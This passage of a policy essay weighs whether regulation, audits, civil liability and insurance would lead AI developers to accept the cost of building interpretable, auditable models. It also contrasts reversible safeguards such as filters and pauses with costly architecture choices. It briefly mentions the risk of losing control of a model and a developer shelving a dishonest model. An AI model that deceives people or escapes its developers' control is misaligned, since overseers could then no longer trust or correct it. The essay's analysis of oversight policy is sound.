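A law that binds every developer could therefore raise the tax developers would accept, but current measures mostly concern tests, documents and company procedures. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. A duty to undergo an audit doesn't in itself require a developer to build an auditable model, because an auditor can examine test results and safety procedures without knowing what any part of the network does. Similarly, a lender can explain why it refused a loan without having a readable credit model.

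The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model. A firm with a turnover of $50bn could face a fine of $1.5bn. If an auditable design lowered the yearly chance of that fine by two percentage points, it would be worth another $30m a year. That is useful but much less than the $300m tax in the earlier example.

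These duties are also harder to enforce if developers can't tell exactly what they cover. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so a signatory that finds the interpretability tax too high can ignore the accord without breaking the law.

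Amodei's proposals have become stricter. In 2025 he preferred disclosure to mandatory interpretability tests, but by June 2026 he wanted compulsory testing for four kinds of risk and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". In November he also called for a law placing independent evaluators inside each company.

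None of these proposals requires readable components either, although *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. A power to block models could indirectly give developers a reason to use readable components. If a regulator refused to approve a model until the developer explained a worrying test result, a readable design might save months of investigation. A developer whose opaque model passed the tests would not have gained this advantage by making it readable.

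Under civil liability, developers would benefit from auditable components only to the extent that these prevent harm or prove that the developer was careful. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants existing civil liability to remain, so that a company that follows the AI rules but fails to take proper care still has to pay for the damage. Courts would still have to decide whether proper care includes choosing a less capable model that people can read.

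Insurance could help with the short horizons described earlier by turning a rare loss into a yearly bill. In the invented example, where the auditable design cuts the yearly chance of a $5bn loss from 4% to 2%, an insurer that added half to the expected loss would charge $300m a year for the opaque system and $150m for the auditable one. An executive would see a saving of $150m every year, even with no incident during their time at the firm. The insurer would first have to believe that the design halves the risk, and nobody has the claims data to show that. Without that data, it would probably ask for the same test results and documents as a regulator.

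### Costs that a developer can reverse

A filter or a delay is much easier to reverse than an architecture. If Anthropic decided that its classifiers blocked too many requests, it could adjust their thresholds or switch them off without retraining Claude. Abandoning a less efficient architecture would mean pretraining a new model and selling the old one until the replacement was ready. A firm that isn't sure a safeguard works will give up more for it if it can reverse the decision.

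Developers can also make up for a delay. During a six-week wait, more chips arrive and researchers find better methods, so a model that starts training in January can be better than one that would have started in November, and the developer may be nearly back on schedule. But an architecture that needs 1.2 times the compute puts the developer six weeks behind with every model.

The benefits also go to different parties. Better security for model weights protects an asset that Anthropic spent a great deal to create, and shelving a dishonest model protects OpenAI's reputation with paying customers. Much of the value of auditable components would go to outsiders. A firm that accepts a six-week delay to protect its weights might therefore refuse the same delay to make its model's components auditable.

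The evidence from pauses and filters therefore applies best to forms of the interpretability tax that are also reversible. A developer who makes a finished model's attention sparse, as Draye and colleagues did, can keep the original weights and return to them if customers complain. A developer who trains a weight-sparse model from the start has no dense version to return to.
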